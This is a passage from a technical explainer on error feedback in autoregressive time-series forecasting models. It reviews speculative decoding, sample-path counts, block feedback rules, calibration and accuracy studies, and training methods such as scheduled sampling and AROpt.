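Neither kind of caching reduces the number of passes that have to happen in a row. Speculative decoding, a technique from language models, does. *Chronos* (2024), the paper on Chronos-2's predecessor, named slow inference as a possible limitation of its larger models and listed speculative decoding among the remedies. Subbaraman, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Time Series Foundation Models with Speculative Decoding*, adapted it to patches of real numbers:

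1. A small, cheap draft model proposes the next K patches, one after another.
2. The large model processes the context and all K proposals in a single pass, which gives its own prediction at every position.
3. Going from left to right, the procedure keeps each proposal with a probability that falls as its distance from the large model's prediction grows.
4. At the first rejection, it uses the large model's prediction instead and discards the remaining proposals. If it keeps all K, the same pass supplies one more patch for free.

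If each of the K proposals in a round is accepted with probability α, the round produces (1 − α^(K+1))/(1 − α) patches on average. With α = 0.9 and K = 3, that is 3.4 patches for each pass of the large model. If a draft pass takes a tenth as long as a large one, the forecast is about 2.6 times faster.

Subbaraman and colleagues tested five model families and got speed-ups of up to 3.05 times in 35 of 38 reported combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy was usually between the draft model's and the large model's. In the worst case, the procedure accepted only 27% of proposals and the forecast took almost three times as long as before. In 12 further combinations, the draft model was at least as accurate as the large one, so the large one was unnecessary.

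This procedure feeds back means or medians, so it speeds up a single point forecast and doesn't produce random paths. The version for language models preserves random sampling exactly by drawing from a correction distribution after each rejection. Subbaraman and colleagues show that for continuous values such a draw takes 1/(1 − β) attempts on average, where β is the overlap between the two models' distributions. At an overlap of 0.95 that is 20 attempts, but only 5% of patches are rejected, so the average is still one attempt per patch. A more basic obstacle, which they also mention, is that exact sampling needs a probability density for each patch, and many forecasting models don't provide one.

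### How many paths are enough?

A quantile estimated from a limited number of paths has a sampling error. For N independent paths and a quantile at level p, its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

where f is the forecast's probability density at that quantile. The density is low in the tails, so tail quantiles need more paths. For a normal distribution, the standard errors in units of the forecast's standard deviation are:

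| Quantile | 100 paths | 1,000 paths | 10,000 paths | Paths needed for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 630 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1,170 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 5,600 |

If the shop's weekly total has a standard deviation of 20 bags, 100 paths estimate its 0.9 quantile with a standard error of 3.4 bags, and 1,000 paths reduce this to 1.1. For the 0.99 quantile, the standard error with 100 paths is 7.5 bags. An event with a probability of 1% also has a 37% chance of appearing in none of the 100 paths.

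Researchers often use fewer paths than this. Baron and colleagues compared methods with 10 paths per series, and Liu and colleagues give 100 as the typical number for the first version of Moirai. Datadog's Toto model draws 256, which took roughly two hours on a 12-task subset of GIFT-Eval when Meyer and colleagues tested it. They got similarly accurate 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles from their own model, t0, by extending its five quantiles into the tails with a simple formula. That works for a single day's sales, but the shop still needs paths to forecast a weekly total.

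Drawing more paths reduces only the sampling error. If the model's coefficient is wrong, as in the earlier worked example, more paths only bring the estimate closer to the wrong quantile.

### Three ways to feed back a block

Call the steps that a model emits in one pass a block. Most current models describe each step of a block by several quantiles, so there is no obvious single value to append to the context. Model developers have used three rules, and their costs differ widely. For a 48-hour forecast in blocks of 16, with a shared first pass:

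| Method | Passes per series | Passes for 1,000 series | Passes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, no feedback | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Feed back the median | 3 | 3,000 | 3 |
| One path per quantile, 9 quantiles | 19 | 19,000 | 3 |
| 100 random paths | 201 | 201,000 | 3 |

The rule that needs the least compute appends the median of each step to the context and discards the other quantiles. Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM similarly append a single median or mean forecast. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) uses the median rule for very long horizons. The model can forecast many patches in one pass, and these forecasts were generally stable up to about 768 steps on synthetic series. Beyond that, it can forecast in blocks, reusing its cache and adding the medians of each finished block to the context.

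With the median rule, uncertainty resets at the start of each new block to that of a one-step-ahead forecast. Suppose daily sales follow a random walk, in which each day's change is independent and has a standard deviation of 1 bag, and the model has learned this process exactly. By day 16, the standard deviation of the forecast is 4 bags, and the 80% interval reaches 5.1 bags either side of the median. On day 17 it should reach 5.3. But the model receives the first 16 medians as if they were observed sales, so its interval for day 17 includes only one day's uncertainty and reaches 1.3 bags either side.

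Liu and colleagues designed Moirai 2.0's rule to keep some of this uncertainty. The rule, known as branching, works as follows for nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9:

1. Forecast the first block from the observed context.
2. Make nine copies of the context. Append the 0.1 quantiles to one copy, the 0.2 quantiles to another, and so on.
3. Forecast the next block from each copy. Each forecast has nine quantiles, so there are now 81 candidate values for every step.
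4. Take the nine quantiles of those 81 values as the forecast, append them to the nine copies, and repeat from step 3.

Without the merging in step 4, the number of copies would grow ninefold with every block. In tests that added one feature at a time, this rule lowered Moirai 2.0's CRPS on GIFT-Eval from 0.553 to 0.533. According to Meyer and colleagues, Chronos-2 also follows one path per quantile, and t0 does the same with five quantiles.

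Merging makes the intervals too narrow even if the model is perfect. In the random walk, the 80% interval at day 32 should reach 7.3 bags on either side. Calculating the 81 candidates and merging them gives 5.5 bags, and that interval contains the true value only 67% of the time. By day 48, after another merge, this falls to 63%. The intervals are too narrow because the nine quantiles count as equally likely values, and none of them represents the most extreme outcomes. For a normal distribution, their variance is only 60% of the true variance. The t0 model weights each quantile by the share of probability around it, which raises this to 76% by the same calculation. Branching also gives only quantiles for each step, not sample paths.

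Under the rule that takes the most computation, the forecaster draws a random value for every step of the block, appends the draws, and continues each path separately. The forecaster then reads the quantiles for each step from all the paths. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this the trajectory method and attribute it to the first version of Toto. In the random walk, this method gives the correct spread at the end of each block because every path continues from its own draw for the last day.

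Adaptive methods decide during the forecast how to proceed. *Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests one on Chronos-2. The method's gains are largest for long horizons, but its computation grows with the square of the number of patches in the horizon, so doubling the horizon takes about four times as much computation. A fixed schedule chosen separately for each task is simpler but was no more accurate than forecasting in one pass.

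### Blocks that could not have happened

Random draws have a problem of their own when the model emits several steps at once. It gives a marginal distribution for each step of the block, and the trajectory method draws from each one independently. As Adler and colleagues write it, for a block of length B,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_B\mid\text{past})\;\approx\;\prod_{j=1}^{B}p(x_j\mid\text{past}).$$

The factors on the right don't condition on earlier values in the block, as the chain rule's factors do. In the earlier weekend example, where the weather makes both days busy or both quiet, independent draws give one busy day and one quiet day half the time. The model then forecasts Monday from a weekend that could not have occurred.

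In the random walk, the change from day 15 to day 16 has a standard deviation of 1 bag. When the two days are drawn independently, it is 5.6 bags. A foundation model has to estimate a series' volatility from its context, and the independent draws in this context make the series look much more erratic than it is.

Jagged contexts can also make a model too confident. Suppose it bases its next forecast on the average of the last 16 days. This average has a standard deviation of 2.4 bags across correctly correlated paths, but only 0.7 with independent draws, because highs and lows cancel within each path. The paths then start the next block too close together. For the same reason, the total for the first 16 days has a standard deviation of 12 bags instead of 39. If the shop used these paths to set its order, it would keep far too little safety stock.

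The median and branching rules have the opposite problem, because they append lines smoother than any real sales record. Meyer and colleagues warn that feeding back the median can oversmooth the forecast.

Block length is therefore a trade-off. Shorter blocks contain fewer steps drawn independently of each other, and one-step blocks avoid the problem entirely. But shorter blocks also require more rounds of feedback, which give errors more chances to build up.

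### How well calibrated are long forecasts?

A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, 80% of outcomes should fall inside its 80% intervals. Adler and colleagues measured the calibration of five foundation models (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong). They also tested two older methods, the classical statistical model ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS, which was trained separately on each dataset. The six datasets contained hourly counts of online reviews, daily shop sales, blood glucose every five minutes, heart rate every second, daily crime reports in New York and monthly US patent filings.

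They used measures that separate calibration from accuracy, because scores such as CRPS mix the two. On the glucose data, ARIMA had the best weighted quantile loss of all seven methods but the worst calibration. Their main measure is the probabilistic calibration error (PCE), which checks each of the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9:

$$\mathrm{PCE}=\frac19\sum_{q}\bigl|\,q-\text{share of outcomes at or below the }q\text{-quantile}\,\bigr|.$$

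If 82% of outcomes fall below the 0.9 quantile, that quantile contributes an error of 0.08 to the average. A PCE of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible. PCE doesn't show whether intervals are too narrow or too wide, so Adler and colleagues also used the centered calibration error (CCE). It subtracts the share of outcomes inside an interval from the share that should be there, and averages the result over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals. A positive CCE means that the intervals contain too few outcomes. They also recorded the width of the intervals, since a forecast can be calibrated without being useful. For example, a shop that forecasts the same long-run distribution of sales for every day may be well calibrated, but its forecast won't show whether next Friday will be busier than usual.

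The foundation models did well over 64 steps. Their PCE was below 0.08 on every dataset except patents, where it was between 0.15 and 0.26, and they were not generally overconfident. On a synthetic series with a coefficient of 0.9, like the one in the earlier worked example, their PCE was between 0.008 and 0.033.

The longer test covered 256 steps and left out heart rate and patents, which had too little data. Adler and colleagues ran Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 with feedback, varying the block length between 16 and 128 steps, and compared branching with 100 random trajectories. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast this far without feedback, served as a comparison.

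All the models that used feedback were overconfident. Shorter blocks made calibration worse under both rules, especially under branching. With branching and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, CCE was often above 0.15. The four intervals are meant to contain 50% of outcomes on average, so a CCE of 0.15 means they contained only 35%. Trajectories were generally better calibrated than branching at the same block length, but they needed about 11 times as many passes after the first block. TiRex and YingLong tended to be better calibrated than either, with no significant overconfidence, and needed much less computation.

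The results for block length are the strongest evidence that feedback does harm, because the model's parameters stay the same and only the number of times it reuses its own output changes. Over 256 steps, blocks of 16 require 15 rounds of feedback, and blocks of 64 require 3. But some of the extra error comes from branching rather than from snowballing in the model's forecasts. Branching narrows the intervals at every merge, as in the random walk, and shorter blocks mean more merges. The trajectory method needs a full distribution to draw from, which Adler and colleagues built by joining the quantiles with straight lines. Those lines run only from the 0.1 to the 0.9 quantile, so they don't define the tails, which hold a fifth of the probability. If the draws rarely or never reach the tails, the paths will spread too little however good the model is.

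The comparison with TiRex and YingLong is weaker evidence. These two models differ from the other three in architecture, training data and training method, any of which could affect calibration at long range. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers need to run one model both ways over the same horizon. Meyer and colleagues did this with t0, and the two approaches differed in accuracy by only a few percent.

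## How much accuracy do current forecasting models lose this way?

Researchers measure snowballing error by comparing a rollout with a forecast that doesn't have it. To make that forecast, some give the model the true values for each block, such as a shop's actual sales, before it forecasts the next. Others run the same model in one pass from the same context. The choice matters because a rollout can be much less accurate than a forecast made with true values but as accurate as a one-pass forecast.

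### What a comparison with true values measures

Feeding back true values removes snowballing error, but it also gives the model information that a real forecaster doesn't have yet, which improves even a perfect model's forecasts. For example, suppose a model has learned the earlier random walk exactly and forecasts 32 days in two blocks of 16. From the original context, its error for day 17 has a standard deviation of 4.1 bags. If it receives the true sales for the first 16 days, this falls to 1 bag. Over the whole second block, its average error is 77% larger without the true values than with them. None of that gap is snowballing error, because no forecast from the original context could be more accurate than this model's.

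The gap depends on the series. If sales tend to return to their usual level, with a coefficient of 0.9 instead of 1, the same calculation gives 17%. On real data, nobody knows the best possible forecast, so we can't directly subtract the error that comes from missing information.

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting*, made both kinds of comparison. They trained TimeMixer, a neural forecasting model, to predict 96 steps at a time, and rolled it out to as many as 720 steps on ETTh1, a standard dataset of hourly readings from an electricity transformer. The error was up to 28.8% higher than with true inputs. They also compared rollouts with models trained to predict the whole horizon at once, using two kinds of network and three datasets. The rollouts matched or beat these models in 7 of 12 cases, and did particularly well on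 ETTh1. So feedback looked expensive on this dataset when the alternative had true inputs, but rollouts compared well with forecasts that had no feedback at all. (The rollout and the whole-horizon forecasts came from separately trained models, so this comparison has a weakness of its own.)

Feng, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *KAIROS*, ran a similar test on ETTh1 with their foundation model, Kairos. It read 2,048 past steps, forecast 128 steps per pass and appended the medians to its context. They then repeated the forecast with true values in place of the medians. The table gives the mean absolute error in each round:

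| Round | Steps | True values fed back | Medians fed back | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–128 | 0.381 | 0.381 | none |
| 2 | 129–256 | 0.395 | 0.437 | 10.6% |
| 3 | 257–384 | 0.368 | 0.422 | 14.9% |
| 4 | 385–512 | 0.382 | 0.419 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 513–640 | 0.407 | 0.462 | 13.6% |

The penalty ranged from 9.79% to 14.85% in rounds 2 to 5. It didn't rise steadily, although the model's own forecasts made up a quarter of the context by round 5. The fluctuations probably mean little, since the error with true values also varied by about 10% between rounds. Feng and colleagues conclude that Kairos controls error accumulation effectively.

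A perfect model could produce almost the same penalties. For a series with a coefficient of 0.98, the calculation used for the random walk gives a penalty of 13% in every round after the first. The penalty stays constant because old observations stop being useful. After 128 steps, only 8% of a deviation from the usual level remains, so a forecast for step 600 is hardly less certain than one for step 200. The Kairos test therefore gives a rough upper limit of about 15% for snowballing error on this dataset, but the real figure could be close to zero.

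### The t0 test over 3,072 steps

Meyer and colleagues included a one-pass forecast in their test of t0, which makes the results easier to interpret. They used 138 series from seven datasets, with solar power, weather, electricity use and similar quantities measured every 5 to 15 minutes. The model used 8,192 past steps to forecast the next 3,072, which is about 11 days at five-minute intervals and 32 days at fifteen-minute intervals.

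t0 normally forecasts 1,024 steps per pass, so this 3,072-step horizon takes three passes with feedback between them. Meyer and colleagues tried two of the feedback rules described earlier, feeding back the median and following one path per quantile. They also made the model forecast all 3,072 steps in one pass. As a baseline, they supplied t0 with the true values after every 1,024 steps, which is impossible in practice.

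The rollout with quantile paths had a CRPS 1.31 times the baseline's. The one-pass forecast, which feeds nothing back, had a CRPS 1.32 times the baseline's. Nearly all of the rollout's 31% increase in error therefore seems to come from doing without the true values rather than from feedback.

The timing of the errors supports the same conclusion. Both rollouts did worst relative to the baseline between steps 2,048 and 2,304, where their errors were 1.6 to 1.8 times as large. The baseline had just received true values for the second time, so its information advantage was greatest at that point. When Meyer and colleagues supplied true values every 32 steps instead, the model's error fell to 0.54 times the baseline's. The rollouts' errors over the last 2,048 steps were 2.5 to 2.6 times as large as that forecast's. How much accuracy a rollout appears to lose therefore depends heavily on how often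 the comparison forecast gets new data.

The differences between the methods a forecaster could use in practice were small. Quantile paths beat one pass in five of the eight 256-step windows after step 1,024 and on four of the seven datasets. They gained about 3% in the last third of the horizon but took 14 times as long to run. The median rollout was less accurate than one pass and took 2.4 times as long. Its CRPS was on average 4.8% higher than the quantile paths'.

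This test may be slightly unfair to the single-pass forecast, which covered 3,072 steps, six times the longest gap t0 was trained to fill (512 steps). A model trained for such long passes might have beaten both rollouts. The rollouts also had only two rounds of feedback, so errors had little chance to build up.

### Chronos-2 with shorter blocks

In *Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models* (October 2026), Kim, Lee and Song tested many more rounds of feedback. They ran Chronos-2 on the 100 tasks of fev-bench, a benchmark that covers seven domains, including energy, retail and healthcare. Chronos-2 forecasts in patches of 16 steps and can produce many patches in one pass. The researchers froze its parameters and varied only the number of patches it forecast before feeding them back. Every forecast started from the same context and received no true values later.

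The next table shows how much each fixed schedule raised MASE relative to one pass, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The 19 longest tasks have horizons of 9 to 18 patches.

| Patches per pass | Rounds of feedback for 18 patches | All 100 tasks | 19 longest tasks | Longest tasks better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | +3.1% (2.0 to 4.4) | +10.7% (6.3 to 16.0) | 0 / 19 |
| 2 | 8 | +1.2% (0.6 to 1.9) | +4.8% (2.2 to 7.7) | 4 / 15 |
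| 4 | 4 | +0.2% (−0.1 to 0.5) | +0.6% (−0.8 to 2.3) | 9 / 10 |

Patch-by-patch forecasting was less accurate than forecasting in one pass on all of the longest tasks, while forecasting in blocks of four patches was not significantly different from one pass. The average over all 100 tasks understates the loss in accuracy, because 34 of them have a horizon of a single patch, where every schedule gives the same forecast. On the other 66, patch-by-patch forecasting raised the error by about 4.7%.

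This test gives the clearest evidence in this section that feedback reduces accuracy, because the model, the data and the starting point stay the same. But Chronos-2 was trained to predict a whole future window at once and was not trained to continue from its own forecasts. A model trained to produce one patch after another might lose less accuracy.

Kim, Lee and Song fed back point forecasts, not random draws, so their figures don't apply directly to sample paths. Part of the loss may come from the overly smooth context that point forecasts create rather than from forecast errors.

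MASE also doesn't measure some of the harm. In the random walk, the best point forecast for every future day is the last observed value. Feeding that value back doesn't change the point forecast or MASE, even though the uncertainty resets at the start of each block. Forecasting in blocks of four patches could therefore give the same MASE as forecasting in one pass and still produce intervals that are far too narrow, like those in Adler and colleagues' calibration tests.

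### A separate schedule for each series

Although blocks of four patches were no better on average, they won 9 of the 19 longest tasks. Kim, Lee and Song asked how much a forecaster could gain by choosing the best schedule for each series. Blocks can differ in length, so a horizon of H patches allows 2^(H−1) schedules, which is 4 for three patches, 1,024 for eleven and 131,072 for eighteen.

They reduced the search with a dynamic program, a method that builds the answer to a long problem from saved answers to shorter ones. With three patches, it works like this:

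1. Forecast patch 1 and save the result.
2. Make two forecasts of patches 1 and 2. One comes from a single pass, and the other continues from the saved patch 1. Save the one with the lower error.
3. Make three forecasts of all three patches. One comes from a single pass, one continues from the saved patch 1, and one continues from the saved forecast of patches 1 and 2. Keep the one with the lowest error.

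This method takes H(H + 1)/2 passes for H patches, which is 66 for 11 patches and 171 for 18. It can miss the best schedule, because a forecast that is slightly worse after two patches may lead to a better third patch. On the 58 tasks with 2 to 11 patches, it still achieved on average 96.7% of the error reduction from trying every schedule.

The dynamic program chose the schedule with the lowest error, which requires knowing the true future values. Compared with forecasting in one pass, it reduced MASE by 3.25% on all tasks and by 9.13% on the 19 longest. A real forecaster can't expect gains that large, because they are partly luck. Suppose two schedules are equally good on average, but for each series, chance makes one's error 5% lower than average and the other's 5% higher. Picking the better one afterwards reduces the error by 5%, but nobody could have known in advance which one to pick.

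To make the choice without hindsight, Kim, Lee and Song trained five small networks on earlier data for the same tasks to rank the candidates using Chronos-2's internal features. The method keeps the one-pass forecast unless at least four of the five networks agree on the same alternative. On a typical task with more than one patch, it changed between 5% and 12% of the forecasts, and on the 19 longest tasks it never switched to patch-by-patch forecasting.

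This produced statistically significant reductions in MASE of 0.20% across all tasks and 0.68% on the longest, or about 6% to 8% of the gain available with hindsight. Results improved on 29 tasks, got worse on 20 and stayed the same on 51. A test with a small version of Moirai gave similar reductions of 0.23% and 0.28%. However, there was no significant gain on tasks that the networks had not seen in training, and the probabilistic forecasts from Chronos-2 did not improve significantly overall.

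The extra passes make the method slow. On the 66 tasks that allow a choice, it took 13.7 times as long as one pass on average, and on the 19 longest it took 103.6 times as long. A typical forecast in the longest group went from 0.25 seconds to 18 seconds. A 0.68% reduction in error would rarely justify the extra time.

### Why the losses differ

The feedback rule explains some of the variation. In the t0 test, a rollout that fed back the median was less accurate than a single pass, but one that followed quantile paths matched it. Kairos feeds back medians, and Kim, Lee and Song used point forecasts throughout. None of these tests measured the accuracy of randomly sampled paths, so their figures are only a rough guide to how much accuracy a shop loses when it draws 100 possible weeks.

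Block length and horizon determine how often a model takes its own output as input. With two rounds of feedback, t0 loses almost no accuracy relative to one pass, while Chronos-2 could lose more than 10% with 17 rounds. These two models are only loosely comparable, but Yehya and colleagues found a related pattern when they trained rollout models with patches of 16 to 256 steps on the same data. Patches of 64 steps gave the lowest average error on GIFT-Eval. Patches of 16 most often had the lowest MASE on short-term tasks, while patches of 128 did best on medium- and long-term tasks.

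In Yehya and colleagues' one-pass models, the shortest patches in the main comparison, 8 steps, did best at every range of horizons, so short patches were not a disadvantage in themselves. These models gain from the finer detail without any extra feedback. The evidence isn't conclusive, because one-pass and rollout models also differ in how they scale their inputs and represent position, and because a longer patch in the rollout models changes both the input and the output.

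How a model is trained can affect its accuracy as much as the number of rounds. *The Power of Architecture* (2025) reports that transformers trained to predict the whole horizon directly were significantly more accurate over long horizons than transformers that forecast autoregressively. It attributes the difference to error accumulation and teacher forcing. However, because the models were trained separately, the comparison can't show whether the autoregressive models lost accuracy by reusing their own forecasts as inputs or had learned to forecast less well to begin with.

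Three versions of Kairos help to separate these effects. Feng and colleagues trained versions that produce one patch of 64 steps per pass, one patch of 128, or two patches of 64. Their MASE on GIFT-Eval was:

| Output per pass | Short-term tasks | Medium-term tasks | Long-term tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch of 64 steps | 0.705 | 0.794 | 0.848 |
| One patch of 128 steps | 0.721 | 0.807 | 0.837 |
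| Two patches of 64 steps | 0.709 | 0.761 | 0.794 |

Predicting two patches of 64 steps per pass instead of one reduces the long-term error by 6.4%. This halves the number of passes, but most of the improvement must come from something other than the reduced feedback. Predicting one patch of 128 steps also halves the number of passes, yet it reduces the long-term error by only 1.3% and raises the medium-term error. Feng and colleagues suggest that separate outputs let the model look up different information for each future patch instead of compressing the whole block into one internal summary.

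Forecasting in larger blocks can preserve the errors of a rollout. In *One Patch, Three Roles*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) froze a model that forecasts one patch at a time and added outputs for the next seven patches. They trained these outputs to imitate the frozen model's rollout. The new version could forecast eight patches per pass and ran 5.54 times faster, with nearly the same accuracy. It fed back its output far less often, but it had learned to reproduce any snowballing error in the original rollout.

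Li and colleagues also trained the same added outputs on the true future values. The version trained to imitate the frozen model's rollout came closer to that rollout than this one did in all 21 runs, but closer to the true values in only 15. The true values were harder to learn, so training on them often gave worse forecasts even though the rollout contained errors.

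## Can a step-by-step model be trained to withstand its own errors?

Teacher forcing never trains a model on inputs that contain its own errors. One remedy is to add such inputs to the training data, but it is unclear what their correct outputs should be. Suppose the model forecasts 30 bags for Saturday and the shop sells 10. The shop's records show Sunday's sales after it sold 10 bags on Saturday, but not what they would have been if it had sold 30.

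### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, uses the recorded Sunday as the target in either case. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) sets out the procedure for one training sequence:

1. Draw a value for the current step from the model's forecast distribution.
2. With probability p, use this draw as the input for the next step. Otherwise, use the true value.
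3. Repeat to the end of the sequence.
4. Adjust the parameters to raise the total log-probability that the model gives to the true values.

Scheduled sampling is named for the way p, the probability of feeding the model its own prediction instead of the true value, starts near 0 and rises during training. Teacher forcing always feeds in the true values, so a transformer can process all steps of a sequence at once. Scheduled sampling has to go through them in order, which makes training slower.

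*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) argues that scheduled sampling is statistically inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, it doesn't arrive at the true joint distribution. In the coffee shop example, suppose the weather makes both weekend days busy or both quiet, and p is 1/2. Half of the Saturdays in the training inputs are then random draws, unrelated to the Sunday that follows. Sunday is always busy after a real busy Saturday, but only half of the time after a drawn one. The best forecast for the mixture is therefore a 75% chance of a busy Sunday after a busy Saturday, and the shop's estimated chance of running out falls from 1/2 to 3/8. With p = 1, the model learns to ignore Saturday, and the estimate falls to 1/4, as if the days were independent.

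Scheduled sampling can therefore make a model less sensitive to its own errors by making it less sensitive to everything that happened before, which is a serious drawback for anyone who needs realistic sample paths. Scheduled sampling hasn't clearly improved accuracy either. Salinas and colleagues found no significant improvement with DeepAR, and Bergsma, Zeyl and Guo, in *SutraNets* (2023), describe the results in forecasting as mixed. *SutraNets* also reports that an adversarial alternative, which trains a second network to detect unrealistic forecasts, brought insignificant gains on electricity and traffic data.

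The objection applies to random draws, but most of the methods below feed back point forecasts. A point forecast is calculated from the past without added noise, so the true next value is a reasonable target for it.

### DAgger and Data as Demonstrator

In imitation learning, DAgger gets the right target by asking the expert:

1. Train the program on the expert's recorded decisions.
2. Let the program act, and record the situations it gets into.
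3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

No expert can tell a forecaster what would have followed a state that never occurred, so Data as Demonstrator, the forecasting version, uses the historical record instead. It runs the model from a true starting point, pairs each forecast with the true value of the *following* step, adds these pairs to the original data and retrains the model. *Machine-learning energy-preserving nonlocal closures for turbulent fluid flows and inertial tracers* (2021) applied a version of this method to a fluid-flow model that became unstable in rollouts, repeating the process 20 times to make the model robust.

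*New Results on Multi-Step Traffic Flow Prediction* (2018) adds an input that gives the number of forecast values already fed back, so the model can respond differently to observed and forecast traffic. This version generates new training pairs in every epoch (one pass through the training data) and keeps the model that does best on validation data.

The record is an imperfect substitute for the expert. If the model forecasts 30 bags for Saturday and the shop sells 10 on both Saturday and Sunday, the new training pair has 30 as its input and 10 as its target. This teaches the model to return quickly to the recorded path, even if another busy day would usually follow a real Saturday of 30 bags. A quick return can help a point forecast, because a forecast of 30 bags is weaker evidence than 30 bags sold, but it makes busy spells too short in a simulation of possible weeks.

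### Penalising the whole rollout

A multi-step loss trains the model on the task it will perform. The model forecasts several steps from a true starting point, feeding back its own output, and training reduces the weighted sum of the errors at all steps:

$$L=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\bigl\|\hat x_{t+k}-x_{t+k}\bigr\|^2.$$

The gradient of this loss runs back through every forward pass, so it reflects how a change in the first forecast affects the later ones. Calculating it requires storing the intermediate results of all K passes. In *AROpt*, Li, Cheng and Gu (2026) found that going from one pass to eight raised a small forecasting model's peak training memory from 1.3 to 8.4 gigabytes and its time per epoch from 3.6 to 25.7 seconds. The added memory and time are a greater obstacle for weather models. Cai and Lin had to halve the batch size to train theirs on rollouts of just two steps, even with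 eight H200 processors.

In *CSU-PCAST*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduce the computing resources needed for multi-step training of a global weather model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They first train it to forecast six hours ahead, then fine-tune it on rollouts of up to eight steps, or two days. The loss covers only the last step, and the gradient stops at the fed-back states. The earlier forecasts therefore determine the input to the last step, but training doesn't adjust them directly. This method is closer to Data as Demonstrator than to the full multi-step loss.

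Multi-step losses can also smooth the forecast. Suppose a storm will bring 20 mm of rain to one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecast that picks one town has an average squared error of 200 per town, while a forecast of 10 mm for both has an error of 100. Training therefore favors the second forecast, although neither town will get 10 mm. Six hours ahead, the storm's path is usually clear, so this averaging reduces the error only a little. It reduces the error more two days ahead, so adding later steps to the loss tends to make the model's forecasts blurrier.

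A loss for probabilistic forecasts removes this incentive. Xiong and colleagues inject random noise to get two forecasts from each starting point, then score the pair with a version of CRPS that penalises forecasts for being too similar to each other and for being far from the outcome. The members of the finished model's 30-member forecasts still differ too little from one another. They compare these forecasts with an operational physics-based system but not with the same model before multi-step fine-tuning, so the gain from that fine-tuning is unknown. They also did not test a one-pass baseline.

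*Adaptive Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Data and Model Fusion* (2026), a study of complex physical systems, found that training a model on its own forecasts did not significantly improve on single-step training. The study still used this method for one test case because of a slight advantage.

### AROpt: giving early errors more weight

AROpt is a multi-step loss for models that forecast in blocks. Let $e_k$ be the mean squared error of block k in a rollout of n blocks. The loss is

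$$e_1+\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\gamma^k\Bigl[(1-\beta)\,e_{k+1}+\beta\,\bigl|e_{k+1}-e_k\bigr|\Bigr],$$

with γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Each block gets half the weight of the one before. If a block's error is smaller than the previous block's, its weight in the gradient falls by a further 20%. (The calculation treats $e_k$ inside the absolute value as a constant, so training can't reduce the loss by making the earlier block worse.)

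Li and colleagues reason that errors should grow along a rollout, so a good forecast after a bad one is probably luck and should influence training less. But errors don't always grow, since a quiet holiday period can be easier to forecast than the busy week before it.

They tested AROpt on iTransformer and three variants of it, which read 96 past steps. The table compares mean squared errors for published one-pass models, an AROpt model that forecasts 96 steps at a time, and a one-pass model trained with AROpt:

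| Model and data | One pass, published (720 steps) | AROpt, eight blocks (768 steps) | AROpt, one pass (720 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iInformer, electricity | 0.255 | 0.229 | 0.203 |
| iFlashformer, electricity | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.222 |
| iInformer, traffic | 0.713 | 0.502 | 0.465 |
| iFlashformer, traffic | 0.524 | 0.448 | 0.421 |
| iFlowformer, weather | 0.363 | 0.333 | 0.325 |

The AROpt rollout beat the published one-pass model in 8 of 12 model-dataset combinations, even though its horizon was slightly longer. But the same training improved one-pass forecasts even more.

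Much of the gain appears in the first 96 steps, before the model has fed anything back, so that part can't come from less feedback error. Over those steps, iInformer's error fell by 31% on electricity and 38% on traffic. iTransformer's published errors were already much lower, and its error fell by only 5% on electricity and rose by 1% on traffic. Li and colleagues took the baseline figures from the original iTransformer paper and didn't retrain those models, so differences in training could explain part of the improvement. AROpt also failed badly in some tests with older designs. With Flowformer, the 96-step error on weather data rose from 0.182 to 0.505.

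### Self-output fine-tuning

Cai and Lin propose a cheaper method for weather models, self-output fine-tuning (SOFT):

1. Train the model to forecast one step ahead from real weather states.
2. Freeze a copy, and use it to forecast the state at time t from the real state one step earlier.
3. Train the original model to forecast the real state at t + 1 from this predicted state.

This resembles a single round of Data as Demonstrator with a rollout one step long, except that the fine-tuning uses only predicted inputs. Cai and Lin first adapted Aurora to each of three regions with 400 epochs of one-step training. They then compared SOFT with other ways of using 50 more epochs. The table gives the average error in surface air temperature after 168 hours, in degrees:

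| Additional training | Taiwan | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 5.25 | 5.30 |
| Two-step rollouts | 2.90 | 4.83 | 5.08 |
| Replay buffer | 2.73 | 4.57 | 4.73 |
| Random noise added to inputs | 2.69 | 5.07 | 4.89 |
| SOFT | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.66 |

The replay buffer stores states from earlier rollouts and reuses them as training inputs. It beat SOFT in Europe on all four main variables, including wind and upper-air temperature. SOFT did best on temperature in the other two regions, where it reduced the error by 14% and 12%.

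Extra training probably isn't the main reason for these gains, because a fifth method, feature matching, used the same 50 epochs and didn't reduce the temperature error in any region. Around Taiwan, training with random noise produced about four-fifths of SOFT's improvement, so most of the benefit there came from training on imperfect inputs of any kind. In Europe, random noise produced less than two-fifths of the improvement, which suggests that the model's own errors have a pattern worth learning. SOFT's forecasts also stayed closer to the distribution of real weather states. Cai and Lin didn't include a one-pass forecast in this comparison.

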